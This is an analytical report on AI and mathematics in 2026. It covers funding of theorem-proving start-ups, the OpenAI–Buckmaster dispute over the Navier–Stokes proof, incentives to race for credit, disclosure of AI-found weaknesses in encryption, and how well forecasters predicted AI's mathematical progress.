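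| Company | Latest reported round | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom Math | $200 million | March 2026 |
| Harmonic | $120 million | November 2025 |
| &Truth | $70 million | 2026 |
| Pramaana Labs | $27 million | June 2026 |
| Math Inc. | $15 million | March 2026 |
| Lanyon AI | $10.6 million | August 2026 |
| Sequent | $2.2 million | November 2026 |

These rounds add up to about $445 million, and Axiom and Harmonic raised 72 per cent of it.

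Public and charitable funders, by contrast, mostly want mathematics itself to move faster. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, runs a programme called expMath to develop AI that can work as a mathematician's co-author. The AI for Math Fund, which the trading firm XTX Markets finances, began in December 2024 with $9.2 million for tools, data and research, less than a twentieth of what Axiom raised in its March funding round.

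In August, OpenAI described a plan to offer 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models. The Free Press Journal reports that the company will also pay for workshops and conferences on major AI-produced results. OpenAI says it wants to speed up discovery. Free access may also win loyal users and goodwill among academics, and famous proofs may help the company recruit, but these benefits are inferences.

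### From theorems to software and chips

Hardly anyone pays for a proof of a conjecture, but the start-ups hope to use the same technology on code, where mistakes are expensive. Hack VC's *why we invested in math inc* argues that as AI systems write more software, the difficulty will be knowing whether it is correct. As an investor in Math Inc., Hack VC has a financial interest in making this argument.

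Harmonic now sells this kind of checking. CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* reports that since October Aristotle has been able to check programs in C and chip designs in Verilog, two widely used languages. Harmonic's product page, *Aristotle*, uses the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used internet software that let a stranger ask a server to repeat a short message and get back a long stretch of the server's memory. A customer could write, "The response is never longer than the request." Aristotle turns that sentence into a Lean theorem, a conventional program translates the C code into Lean, and Aristotle then looks for a proof.

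The proof covers every request, including those an ordinary test wouldn't try. But the AI writes the theorem from the customer's sentence, so it can mistranslate the sentence, as also happens in formal mathematics. Jonathan Gorard, the founder of Lanyon AI, criticises Lean-based products for this. His system generates the code and the proof together from one formal specification, so the code and proof always match, but the specification may still not match what the customer meant.

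The Harmonic page reports that Aristotle found bugs deep in a chip design, and that it made a C library 31 to 38 per cent faster while proving that the new code met the same specification. These are the company's own case studies, and they show that a product exists but not yet that many people will pay for it.

### Competition from general models

A specialist company also has to compete with the large developers' general models. The h1 experiments showed that a general model in a simple loop can match elaborate provers, and Alpöge used Claude in his work on the Riemann hypothesis. According to the magazine Inc. Russia, nine days after his announcement Axiom published formal proofs that extended the method from that work to two further classes of number systems. The proofs assume three published theorems, and at the end of November they had not had a full independent check.

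Specialists may do better by building what general models need. In November Axiom announced that its agents had formalised the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry, turning about 7,654 pages into 16 million lines of Lean. Mathlib had covered little of that field. Any prover, including a competitor's, could use such a library. Axiom also trains its own models, and it isn't obvious which of the two investments will keep its value as general models improve.

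### Effort goes where checking is easy

A more general worry is that developers will concentrate on whatever a program can score, even if other things matter more. Training on verifiable rewards directly encourages this. The commercial products also encourage it, because a customer can easily require that a reply be no longer than the request, but can't easily require that a medical app give sensible advice.

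Ranjan Rajagopalan, who runs Pramaana Labs, thinks people exaggerate this limit because many of the hardest problems are "not unsolvable; they are unformalised". He is partly right, since much of a tax code consists of rules a computer could apply. But tax disputes often depend on whether an expense was reasonable or what a payment was really for, and somebody has to settle those questions before a proof engine can be used. OpenAI's olympiad team was trying to avoid the same limit when it trained a model on prose proofs. If that approach works well outside mathematics, developers will have less reason to favour subjects with exact checkers.

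### How well documented each incentive is

The best-supported reason for putting compute into mathematics is model evaluation, because OpenAI has explained its use of open problems for this purpose and published results. Its staff have also said plainly that they see mathematics as preparation for automated research. The technical literature explains why mathematics is useful for training, but the companies haven't disclosed how much compute they devote to it. Google reports savings from better algorithms, but these come mostly from chip routines and scheduling, so they do little to explain why developers put compute into proving theorems.

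The evidence of a commercial motive is strong for start-ups, whose investors have paid for the prospect of verified software, and weaker for the large developers. Altman's 2021 slides show that OpenAI saw a mathematical milestone as a selling point, but not how far publicity, recruitment or goodwill influenced its decision to run 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes five years later.

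## How do these incentives affect racing, credit and disclosure?

OpenAI launched its Navier–Stokes effort on 1 September 2026, the day it heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. Credit for a theorem goes mostly to whoever publishes first, so a company that uses theorems to test and advertise its models has good reason to hurry. Within a week, OpenAI had a proof and was in a public dispute with two mathematicians.

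### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent about a year on related fluid equations. Buckmaster describes this as a personal collaboration that involved neither employer. They started from a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, in which an outside force drives the fluid until its motion breaks down. The earlier results needed a rough force, and Buckmaster and Alpöge wanted a smooth one. They used Claude, OpenAI's Codex and other models. By Buckmaster's account, they had a proof for the Euler equations on 15 August and checked it in Lean on 22 August. They would have liked to spend some weeks making it readable.

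The rumours disrupted this plan. OpenAI says it realised only later that the rumours were about Buckmaster and Alpöge, and says it wrongly believed the two had solved Navier–Stokes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company started work after hearing that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem. "We were curious if ours could do it too," he wrote, according to Axios.

On 3 September Buckmaster emailed a mathematician at OpenAI to say that he and Alpöge would soon publish, but he did not name the problem. By his account, the mathematician asked for details to avoid competing, and offered computing power. OpenAI's agents found their Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September. OpenAI's staff spoke to Buckmaster twice on 6 September, the day Lean verified the proof.

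OpenAI says it offered to release the results at the same time and to recognise Buckmaster and Alpöge's priority in a joint announcement. Buckmaster says he heard two proposals. Under one, he and Alpöge would publish their Euler result and OpenAI would publish Navier–Stokes a day later. Under the other, he alone would write the Navier–Stokes paper and acknowledge that OpenAI's model had solved the problem.

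Axios reports that Buckmaster also accuses Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI of pushing to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge works for Anthropic. Buckmaster further alleges that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck replied, "Why would you ruin your career?" OpenAI's post mentions neither exchange. Alpöge wasn't on the calls, so the allegations rest on Buckmaster's account alone.

Buckmaster declined both offers. He and Alpöge published their proofs and Lean code on 7 September, and Buckmaster added a statement about the calls. OpenAI announced its result 12 hours later, according to Quanta Magazine. Stan (2026) complained in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* that OpenAI had presented its result on a press call before outsiders could read the proof. The company's post, dated the same day, includes the paper and the Lean code.

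### Did OpenAI use the pair's ideas?

Both sides agree that a rumour started OpenAI's effort, but they disagree about whether OpenAI also learned which approach to take. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that the company turned to "forcing", the version of the problem with an outside force, after it heard about his work. He found this suspicious because he knew of almost nobody else trying that version.

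OpenAI responds that it gave all four official versions of the problem, two of which allow a force, to different groups of agents. Bubeck told reporters, "We did not use their prompt or models or proof," according to Howlett in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Altman said the approaches appeared to be different, but Buckmaster disputes this, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career*. Howlett reports that the two Euler proofs are very different, but that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's.

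That similarity is weak evidence of copying, because the method was already in print. The European Mathematical Society (2026) points out that the solution closely follows a strategy of Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose papers OpenAI cites. OpenAI's agents might have found those papers in their stored copy of the internet. Dated prompts would be more informative, because they would show when and why OpenAI's staff moved agents to the forced versions. OpenAI didn't publish these prompts with the proof.

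Buckmaster was also concerned that he and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex. He says he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions and got no answer. OpenAI later denied that its researchers or agents had seen the work before publication, but conceded a small possibility that de-identified data had helped improve its models. The Euler proof existed almost two weeks before OpenAI began training its new model on 28 August, so the drafts could in principle have been in the training data. But OpenAI's agents solved the Euler problem without a force, which Buckmaster and Alpöge hadn't done, so the agents can't simply have copied that proof from the drafts.

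Buckmaster wrote that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used his data and wasn't accusing anyone. Other researchers can reduce the risk of their data being used, though account settings can't protect them from rumours. According to Axios, OpenAI says it doesn't train on enterprise customers' data by default, and users of personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out.

### The race as a game

Suppose two laboratories each have a machine-written proof of the same theorem. Each can rush, which means publishing at once, or wait a month and write a readable paper. Being first is worth 10 points, which they split if they publish together, and a readable paper is worth another 3. (These numbers are invented.)

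If laboratory B waits, A gets 10 points by rushing and 5 + 3 = 8 by waiting. If B rushes, A gets 5 by rushing and 3 by waiting. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They end up with 5 points each, although each would have had 8 if both had waited.

If being first is worth V and a readable paper is worth C, rushing is the best reply whenever C is less than V/2. Journals and prize committees could reduce the incentive to rush by giving some credit to an independent proof that appears soon after the first. They could also use dated deposits to decide who was first. As soon as a laboratory had a proof, it would deposit a digital fingerprint of the Lean file with a third party. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal the proof, but the laboratory could later use it to show that it had that exact file on that date.

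| Rule for credit | Both wait | A waits, B rushes | Both rush | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to publish gets all 10 | 8, 8 | 3, 10 | 5, 5 | Rush |
| Second to publish gets 3 of the 10 | 8, 8 | 6, 7 | 5, 5 | Wait |
| First to deposit gets all 10 (here A) | 13, 3 | 13, 0 | 10, 0 | Wait |

Each cell gives A's points and then B's. With these numbers, waiting becomes the best reply only when the second laboratory gets more than a fifth of the credit.

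A laboratory often doesn't know whether it has a rival. If it puts the probability of a rival at r, it gains rV/2 on average by rushing and loses C, so rushing is worthwhile when r is greater than 2C/V, which is 60 per cent here. A rumour can push r past that point even if the rumour is wrong about what the rival has proved. Buckmaster's behaviour fits this. He apologised for the quality of the Euler paper, which he called "AI slop", and blamed outside pressure for its early release.

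The game leaves out a lot. Real laboratories compete repeatedly, so one that waits may expect the other to wait next time. The two sides in September also had different results, and one had far more computing power. A deposit would have established the date of the Euler proof and given its authors time to write, but OpenAI recognised their priority on forced Euler anyway. The dispute was mostly about who had the idea of attacking Navier–Stokes in this way, and depositing a finished proof would do little to settle that. Deposits also wouldn't stop a company from launching 10,000 agents when it hears a rumour, because it could still hope to deposit first.

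OpenAI tried to share credit by proposing a joint announcement. By Buckmaster's account, the proposal failed partly because OpenAI wanted to decide who would get credit.

### The declarations of June and September

Mathematicians had complained about these incentives before the dispute. On 2 June, Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026) published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. They object that companies announce results in press releases "on market timelines", before other mathematicians can evaluate them, and that such announcements tend to exaggerate the AI's role and hide earlier human work.

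The declaration recommends that mathematicians disclose the tools and computing resources they used, look for the sources that made a new result possible, and say so when they can't trace them. They should still submit results to peer-reviewed journals. Developers should get consent before training on mathematicians' work, and industry employees should be free to speak about company policy. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

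One co-author, Michael Harris of Columbia University, said the main laboratories were in "a competition to the death" and were using mathematics to attract investment, according to The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026). Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* reports that in August OpenAI expressed "deep respect and understanding" for the signatories' concerns and said that attribution must be honest.

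On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medal winners issued a statement. They called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. They argued that companies harm mathematics by treating its problems as a benchmark. They also shared Terence Tao's earlier view that famous problems matter partly because solving them brings new methods. Digi24's *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI* prints a translation of the statement.

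Tao (2026) invited other mathematicians to sign. His own signature was notable because he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. According to Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, Tao has since written that the situation "has [deteriorated] markedly". In the same week, other leading mathematicians launched the Association for Human Mathematics, which they had started planning before the Navier–Stokes news.

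### The advisory group

On 21 September OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that it was working with an outside panel. The panel is the group of the same name at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and the nine members listed on the group's website, AGMAI, match those named in press reports of the announcement. The members include Timothy Gowers and Nikhil Srivastava, an organiser of First Proof.

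According to AGMAI, OpenAI approached some of the group's members about an advisory board, and they decided, with the company's agreement, to create an independent group instead. *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group* (Rai, 2026) says, less accurately, that OpenAI formed the group. The members take no payment and will advise any AI company whose models affect mathematics. Rai reports that they are free to criticise OpenAI in public but won't advise it on how fast to pursue its internal research. They can therefore influence how OpenAI publishes its results, but not whether it races to get them.

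Their first task was to advise on the release of more than 100 results that OpenAI said it already had. OpenAI published its much larger collection on 6 October. The company says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it drew on the group's public recommendations. It put the manuscripts in an online repository with procedures for revising and citing them.

OpenAI said it was looking for a site run by the mathematical community that would meet the group's guidelines, which implies that the company's own repository didn't fully meet them. It also promised better citations and clearer exposition in future releases, but mathematicians had to read the 722 manuscripts in October without these improvements.

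### The case for publishing quickly

Delaying publication also has drawbacks. While a company holds back a proof, other people can't use it and may spend months on a problem that has already been solved. OpenAI says that its unit-distance result in May had already inspired further work by August. The results are also free to read. OpenAI says it also publishes to tell the public how quickly its models are improving.

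This defence is strongest for short proofs that people can follow and weaker for the long Navier–Stokes manuscript, though even unreadable Lean code can be worth releasing early. Anthropic's staff cut the Riemann proof to a small fraction of its length within five days of publication, but Alpöge's colleagues could perhaps have done the same before he released it. Dated deposits would make such a delay safer for the author, but they would also make it easier to withhold a result. They would need to stop counting after a deadline, perhaps of a month or two.

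### The Riemann proof and the stock market

Alpöge announced the Riemann proof shortly after Anthropic's initial public offering. He wrote that he had obtained the result on Monday 16 November and had waited several days to share it. "The precise timing is horrible," he added. Quanta Magazine presumes he meant the offering.

Alpöge waited a few days to release the proof because he had meant to clean up the code first. He released it himself, and Anthropic had made no official announcement by the time Quanta reported the result. Nobody has produced evidence that the public offering affected when he finished or published the proof, although a famous theorem may well help a newly listed company, and Harris had warned about such motives in June.

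### Results about encryption

A company may have good reasons to keep quiet about a weakness in encryption, because publishing it too early might do harm, whereas publishing a theorem about prime numbers too early does no obvious harm.

Much of today's encryption depends on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve. No such machine exists yet, but in 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published replacements designed to resist one. Two of them, ML-KEM for setting up keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

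On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, containing results found by unreleased Claude models. One paper gives a quantum method that is faster than earlier ones on some of the underlying problems, but only for keys far larger than any in use. Anthropic said its tests found that the method could not threaten widely used systems, and it still counts both standards among the strongest available. Anews' *Anthropics AI finds weak spot in future encryption* (2026) reports that the company said it had less long-term confidence in "structured" lattices, which have extra algebraic patterns that make encryption more efficient. The other three papers raised its confidence in lattices without that structure.

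The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 researchers, also found no practical threat. It estimated that breaking today's encryption this way would take at least a 302-digit number of operations, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). The panel expects improvements, though nobody knows whether they could ever make the method practical. It advises organisations to keep moving to the new standards and to combine schemes that rely on different mathematics, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

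Anthropic showed drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government before it published. This gave experts time to check the work, but news of it spread before publication. On Friday 27 November, Scott Aaronson wrote that a "major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis" was coming and would not endanger systems in use. On Sunday, an Anthropic engineer, Steve Weis, linked to the review group's new website. He then said his post was not an announcement, but people had already begun to speculate that AI had broken common encryption.

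Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, reassured cryptocurrency owners on Monday. He later asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left the reassurance to people like him, according to The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026).

### What laboratories may be holding back

Aaronson also said he was "virtually certain" that AI laboratories hold cryptographic "bombshells", citing several reliable sources he did not name. AIAIAI's *Math* (2026), a news digest summarising reports in Axios and the Guardian, labels this a rumour. At least part of what his sources told him may have concerned the lattice papers that Anthropic published two days after those reports.

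On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's secret communications, said publicly that leading AI companies had privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption. An unnamed US official said the warning concerned a different discovery from Anthropic's but wouldn't say which companies had reported the weaknesses, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The NSA and two other US government bodies added that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption in use.

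| Claim | Who makes it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models found a faster quantum method for some lattice problems | Anthropic | Published with machine-checked proofs; outside reviewers see no practical threat |
| AI companies have reported unknown weaknesses in current encryption | The NSA | Official, but without details |
| The NSA's warning concerns a discovery other than Anthropic's | An unnamed US official | Reported by the press |
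| Laboratories hold cryptographic "bombshells" | Aaronson, from unnamed sources | Rumour |

### Publication or coordinated disclosure

People who find a flaw in software usually tell its maker first, allow time for a repair and then publish. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, fits encryption less well because organisations may need years to replace a standard in all their hardware and software. Keeping a flaw secret during that time also can't protect everything. The NSA warns that adversaries already collect encrypted data to read once they have the means.

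Secrecy becomes less useful as more companies build similar models. If there is a 10 per cent chance each month that somebody else finds the same weakness in an encryption method, the chance that it stays secret for a year is 0.9¹², or about 28 per cent. A rumour that the weakness exists may lead others to find it sooner. OpenAI's reaction on 1 September suggests that laboratories try harder once they believe a problem can be solved, and people trying to break encryption might do the same. Thieves may also steal a result that a company keeps secret, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out.

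Still, publishing a practical attack before anyone can defend against it would give it to everyone at once. For such a weakness, private disclosure with a fixed publication date seems better, even if the date has to be far off. The argument for delay is much weaker when a result has no practical use, as reviewers found was the case with Anthropic's result. A short statement on the Friday about which systems were safe would probably have prevented much of the alarm, though competitors could also have used it to work out roughly where to look.

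Dated deposits could also give a company less reason to publish a weakness early or drop hints about it, because it would lose less credit by staying silent if it could later prove when it found the weakness.

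## How well was this progress forecast?

Most forecasters expected AI to improve at mathematics much more slowly than it did. Their predictions were a few years too late for some benchmark scores and up to several decades too late for the famous proofs of 2026. Published forecasts would therefore have been a poor guide for a company that was keeping a mathematical result secret and had to guess how soon somebody else would find it.

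### Scores on competition problems

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score that any AI system would reach on MATH, a collection of competition problems with short answers. The best score was then 6.9 per cent. Forecasters on the website Hypermind expected 12.7 per cent by 30 June 2022, 21 per cent in 2023, 31 per cent in 2024 and 52 per cent in 2025. Steinhardt thought even this predicted progress was surprisingly fast, but the actual best score was 50.3 per cent in June 2022 and 69.6 per cent a year later (Steinhardt 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). In September 2024 OpenAI's o1 model scored about 95 per cent.

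The 2022 score came from Google's model Minerva, and Google published it on the day the forecast fell due. The previous record was about 7 per cent, so the forecast of 12.7 per cent would have been too high if Google had published a day later.

Forecasters then adjusted. In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own forecast for June 2023, and the actual score was at the 41st percentile of that forecast, so he had expected slightly too much progress. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting website, did about as well. In a separate tournament, AI experts seemed to do better than superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. In the first round the superforecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance to a score above 55 per cent in 2024, and AI systems passed that level within a year.

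### The bet on olympiad gold

In early 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, published differing forecasts of how AI would perform at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI built before one of the olympiads of 2022 to 2025 would win gold at that olympiad under the students' time limits. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached a gold-medal score in July 2025, and Christiano conceded.

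The Brier score is a common way to grade such forecasts. It is (p − outcome)², where p is the forecast probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

| Chance given to gold by 2025 | Score, given that an AI won gold | Score if none had |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 8% | 0.846 | 0.006 |
| Yudkowsky, 16% | 0.706 | 0.026 |
| A coin toss, 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

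Yudkowsky scored better than Christiano, but both scored much worse than a forecast of 50 per cent would have. That doesn't make either forecast unreasonable, since events with a 16 per cent chance happen about one time in six. If the true chance was 10 per cent, a forecaster who always said 8 per cent would average a Brier score of 0.0904 over many similar questions, and one who always said 16 per cent would average 0.0936 (lower is better). It would take about 900 independent questions for that difference to reach twice its standard error.

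One event can still shift trust a little. Yudkowsky had thought gold twice as likely as Christiano had, so someone who trusted both men equally beforehand could now favour Yudkowsky's view by two to one. If no AI had won gold, the same person could have favoured Christiano's view by only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 to one. Christiano first recommended this calculation, then agreed with readers that it was too strong, because neither man had thought about the question for long.

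People with more information also did poorly. On Manifold, where users bet play money, the market *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* put the chance for 2025 at 51 per cent in late May, 44 per cent on 1 July and 38 per cent on 9 July, the day before the olympiad began. The rules required a report within a month of the contest, so the price also reflected doubts about whether any company would enter and publish in time.

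### Dates for famous problems

In a 2000 essay, Timothy Gowers suggested that computers could become good enough at proving theorems to transform pure mathematics within a century. He was right about the direction, but a window that long is little help in predicting the timing.

Later forecasters gave more specific dates but still expected a long wait. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

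The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked a panel of AI experts whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by certain dates (LEAP, 2025). Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, 277 experts answered. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025) and a 20 per cent chance by 2030 (AIgazine, *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*). If the Riemann proof counts, these forecasts have Brier scores of 0.16 and 0.64. Averaging the scores would be misleading, because a single proof settles both forecasts.

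Todd, a panel member, was more optimistic about benchmarks than most of the panel. He expected a FrontierMath score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026, but the best score was already 40 per cent at the end of 2025 and reached 94 per cent by September 2026. Only 23 per cent of the experts had expected AI to saturate the benchmark by 2030. Todd also gave AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a Millennium-type problem by December 2027.

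Forecasts over a single year were sometimes much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was about right.

Some people also guessed correctly that AI would be involved, though they couldn't say when. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström recalls saying in September 2025 that he would bet on AI rather than a human to settle the Riemann hypothesis. On Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, 225 forecasters gave AI a 40 per cent chance of solving the next Millennium problem.

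A few people got the timing right too. In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet Daniel Litt $200, at even odds, that somebody would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026, and won with about six weeks to spare. In July 2026 someone called Myk posted a story in which the hypothesis is settled on 21 November, the day the Lean organisations actually certified the proof. The same story also has Gödel's theorems overturned in February 2027, so the first date was presumably luck.

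| Forecast made | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Hypermind forecasters: 12.7% on MATH in June 2022 | 50.3% | – |
| 2021 | The same: 52% on MATH in June 2025 | About 95% by September 2024 | – |
| Early 2022 | Christiano: 8% chance of olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold-medal scores in July 2025 | 0.85 |
| Early 2022 | Yudkowsky: 16% chance of the same | As above | 0.71 |
| December 2024 | AI researchers: long-standing problem solved in about 2054 | Navier–Stokes proof claimed in September 2026 | – |
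| 9 July 2025 | Manifold users: 38% chance of gold that month | Gold-medal scores | 0.38 |
| August 2025 | Todd: 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | – |
| August–September 2025 | FRI's experts: 20% chance of a Millennium problem by 2030 | Riemann proof passed Lean checks in November 2026 | 0.64, if it counts |
| Mid-November 2026 | Metaculus: Riemann hypothesis settled in 2035 | As above | – |

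### Why so many forecasts were too slow

Christiano said in 2022 that he had almost no trend to extrapolate because few people had invested in theorem proving. He and his readers mostly discussed what specialised tools could do. One reader, who had served on the jury of another hard competition, argued that five of the six 2015 olympiad problems might suit such tools, which could then score 35 points without much general ability. In 2025, OpenAI's model did score 35, but it was a general reasoning model working without tools. Tracking only specialised provers would have missed most of the progress that led to this result.

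People who did follow general models also underestimated their progress. Todd writes that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast numbers halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued. Steinhardt made a similar mistake in 2022. He listed several possible sources of improvement and expected only some to work, but most did.

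Todd also misjudged what low scores meant. If a score doubles from 2 to 4 per cent and keeps doubling at the same pace, it will reach 16 per cent after two more steps, while someone who expects it to gain 2 points per step will predict 8 per cent. Doubling has to stop before 100 per cent, but the best FrontierMath score rose from under 2 per cent to 40 per cent in 13 months, averaging at least one doubling every three months.

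Forecasters also judged how hard a problem would be for machines by how hard it is for people. Christiano was most confident that AI would fail on the hardest olympiad problems, and gave it a 4 per cent chance of solving one by 2025. A reader pointed out that a program with the right tool can prove one of the hard problems from 2005 in one line. The autumn's results suggest that the gap for machines between FrontierMath, whose problems have known answers, and research that needs new insight was smaller than Todd expected.

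The same habit may explain the late dates for the Riemann hypothesis, since the best evidence of its difficulty was that people had failed to prove it for 167 years. According to a post that thezvi quotes, Terence Tao said about five weeks before the proof that it would need something beyond current AI, and suggested "maybe 2050". Claude did no better, giving a 0.05 per cent chance of a proof within 40 days and calling anything above 0.5 per cent badly miscalibrated. Aaronson was more cautious. When somebody at dinner the night before the announcement asked him whether an AI proof was still several years away, he advised against being sure (Aaronson 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

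### Too fast, or lost on a technicality

Many prominent forecasts about AI in general expected progress too soon. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions and judged only the one about olympiad gold correct. The failed predictions included AI being smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and AI writing 90 per cent of code. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its hit rate isn't typical. Todd's check found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, as events they expected in six months took six to eighteen.

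Confident predictions of a breakthrough would also have been wrong in most earlier years. On Metaculus, clearthis and Caracoa asked whether AI would settle a Millennium problem by the end of June 2025, and users put the chance at 1 per cent. No AI system had done so by then, so the forecast has an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0001.

Other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would reach gold-medal level but lost their bets because of the rules. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* records that people traded about $1 million on the betting site Polymarket on whether an AI would win olympiad gold in 2025. Two companies had reached a gold-medal score, but the rules relied on two organised challenges to declare a winner, and the last trades valued "yes" at a tenth of a cent. One of those challenges required an open-source system. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*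 describes a private bet whose author had that condition removed.

Forecasts about Millennium problems have the same difficulty. FRI's question counts substantial AI assistance, so the Riemann proof should qualify even if Alpöge deserves most of the credit. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires that the AI be "operating independently" and that the proof appear in a peer-reviewed journal, and no proof had met both conditions by early December 2026. Even a forecast about ordinary papers can be hard to settle. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* revisits a January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer its author thought the prediction had clearly failed, but later decided that the outcome was more ambiguous.

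### What people changed their minds about

Forecasts of when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved moved earlier during 2026, but were still much too late. In July the central estimate on Metaculus was in the 2040s. Days before the proof it was 2035, even though OpenAI had already released its Navier–Stokes and quasi-Riemann results. Many users don't update their numbers often, so the estimate probably lagged behind their views. Specialists were also surprised. Jonathan Keating had called the quasi-Riemann result a colossal shock and said the full proof was "several orders of magnitude more shocking", according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*.

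Traders then raised the price of a resolution of P versus NP before 2028 from 5 per cent to over 50 within about a week. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The rise multiplied the odds by more than 19, from 1:19 to over 1:1. The Riemann proof alone would justify this only if it were more than 19 times as likely if P versus NP is resolved before 2028 as if it isn't. thezvi calls the rise an overreaction, though he thinks 5 per cent was too low.

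It is harder to measure how much people revised their forecasts about AI in general, because few said in advance how they would react. Christiano, who did, wrote in 2022 that olympiad gold by 2025 might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, which would double the odds from 1:3 to 2:3. Transformative AI would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

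Most reactions to the Riemann proof included no numbers. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, concluded that AI systems would soon automate their own improvement (Hindustan Times, *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*). Häggström thinks this could begin within months (*Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, 2026), but he had already argued for very short timelines, so the proof mainly strengthened his existing view. thezvi mostly didn't change his views, because earlier mathematical results had already persuaded him.

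### A warning sign or a favourable case

The best argument for treating the Riemann proof as a warning sign is that people had named it as one beforehand. In 2024 the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who later logged the checks of the proof, said he wouldn't want to meet an AI that could prove the hypothesis. Because the test was named in advance, developers couldn't have picked it afterwards from the many solved problems they could announce. Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the proof should work for anything one can definitely test, including ways to make AI better at building AI.

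One reply is that the hypothesis may have been easier than everyone thought. Häggström quotes Nate Soares, who grants this but answers that much more efficient AI algorithms may then also be easier to find than expected. That is a reason to be less certain about how hard such algorithms are to find, but it isn't direct evidence that finding them is easy, since most AI research has no exact checker.

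Understanding AI describes the opposite possibility, that the ability to prove such a theorem doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. AI models might then solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

The forecasting record partly supports this second view, though forecasters also underestimated progress outside mathematics. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for 2025 was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Todd reports that most forecasters also underestimated AI's progress in competitive programming and the length of software tasks it can complete. In all these fields, a computer can check much of the work.

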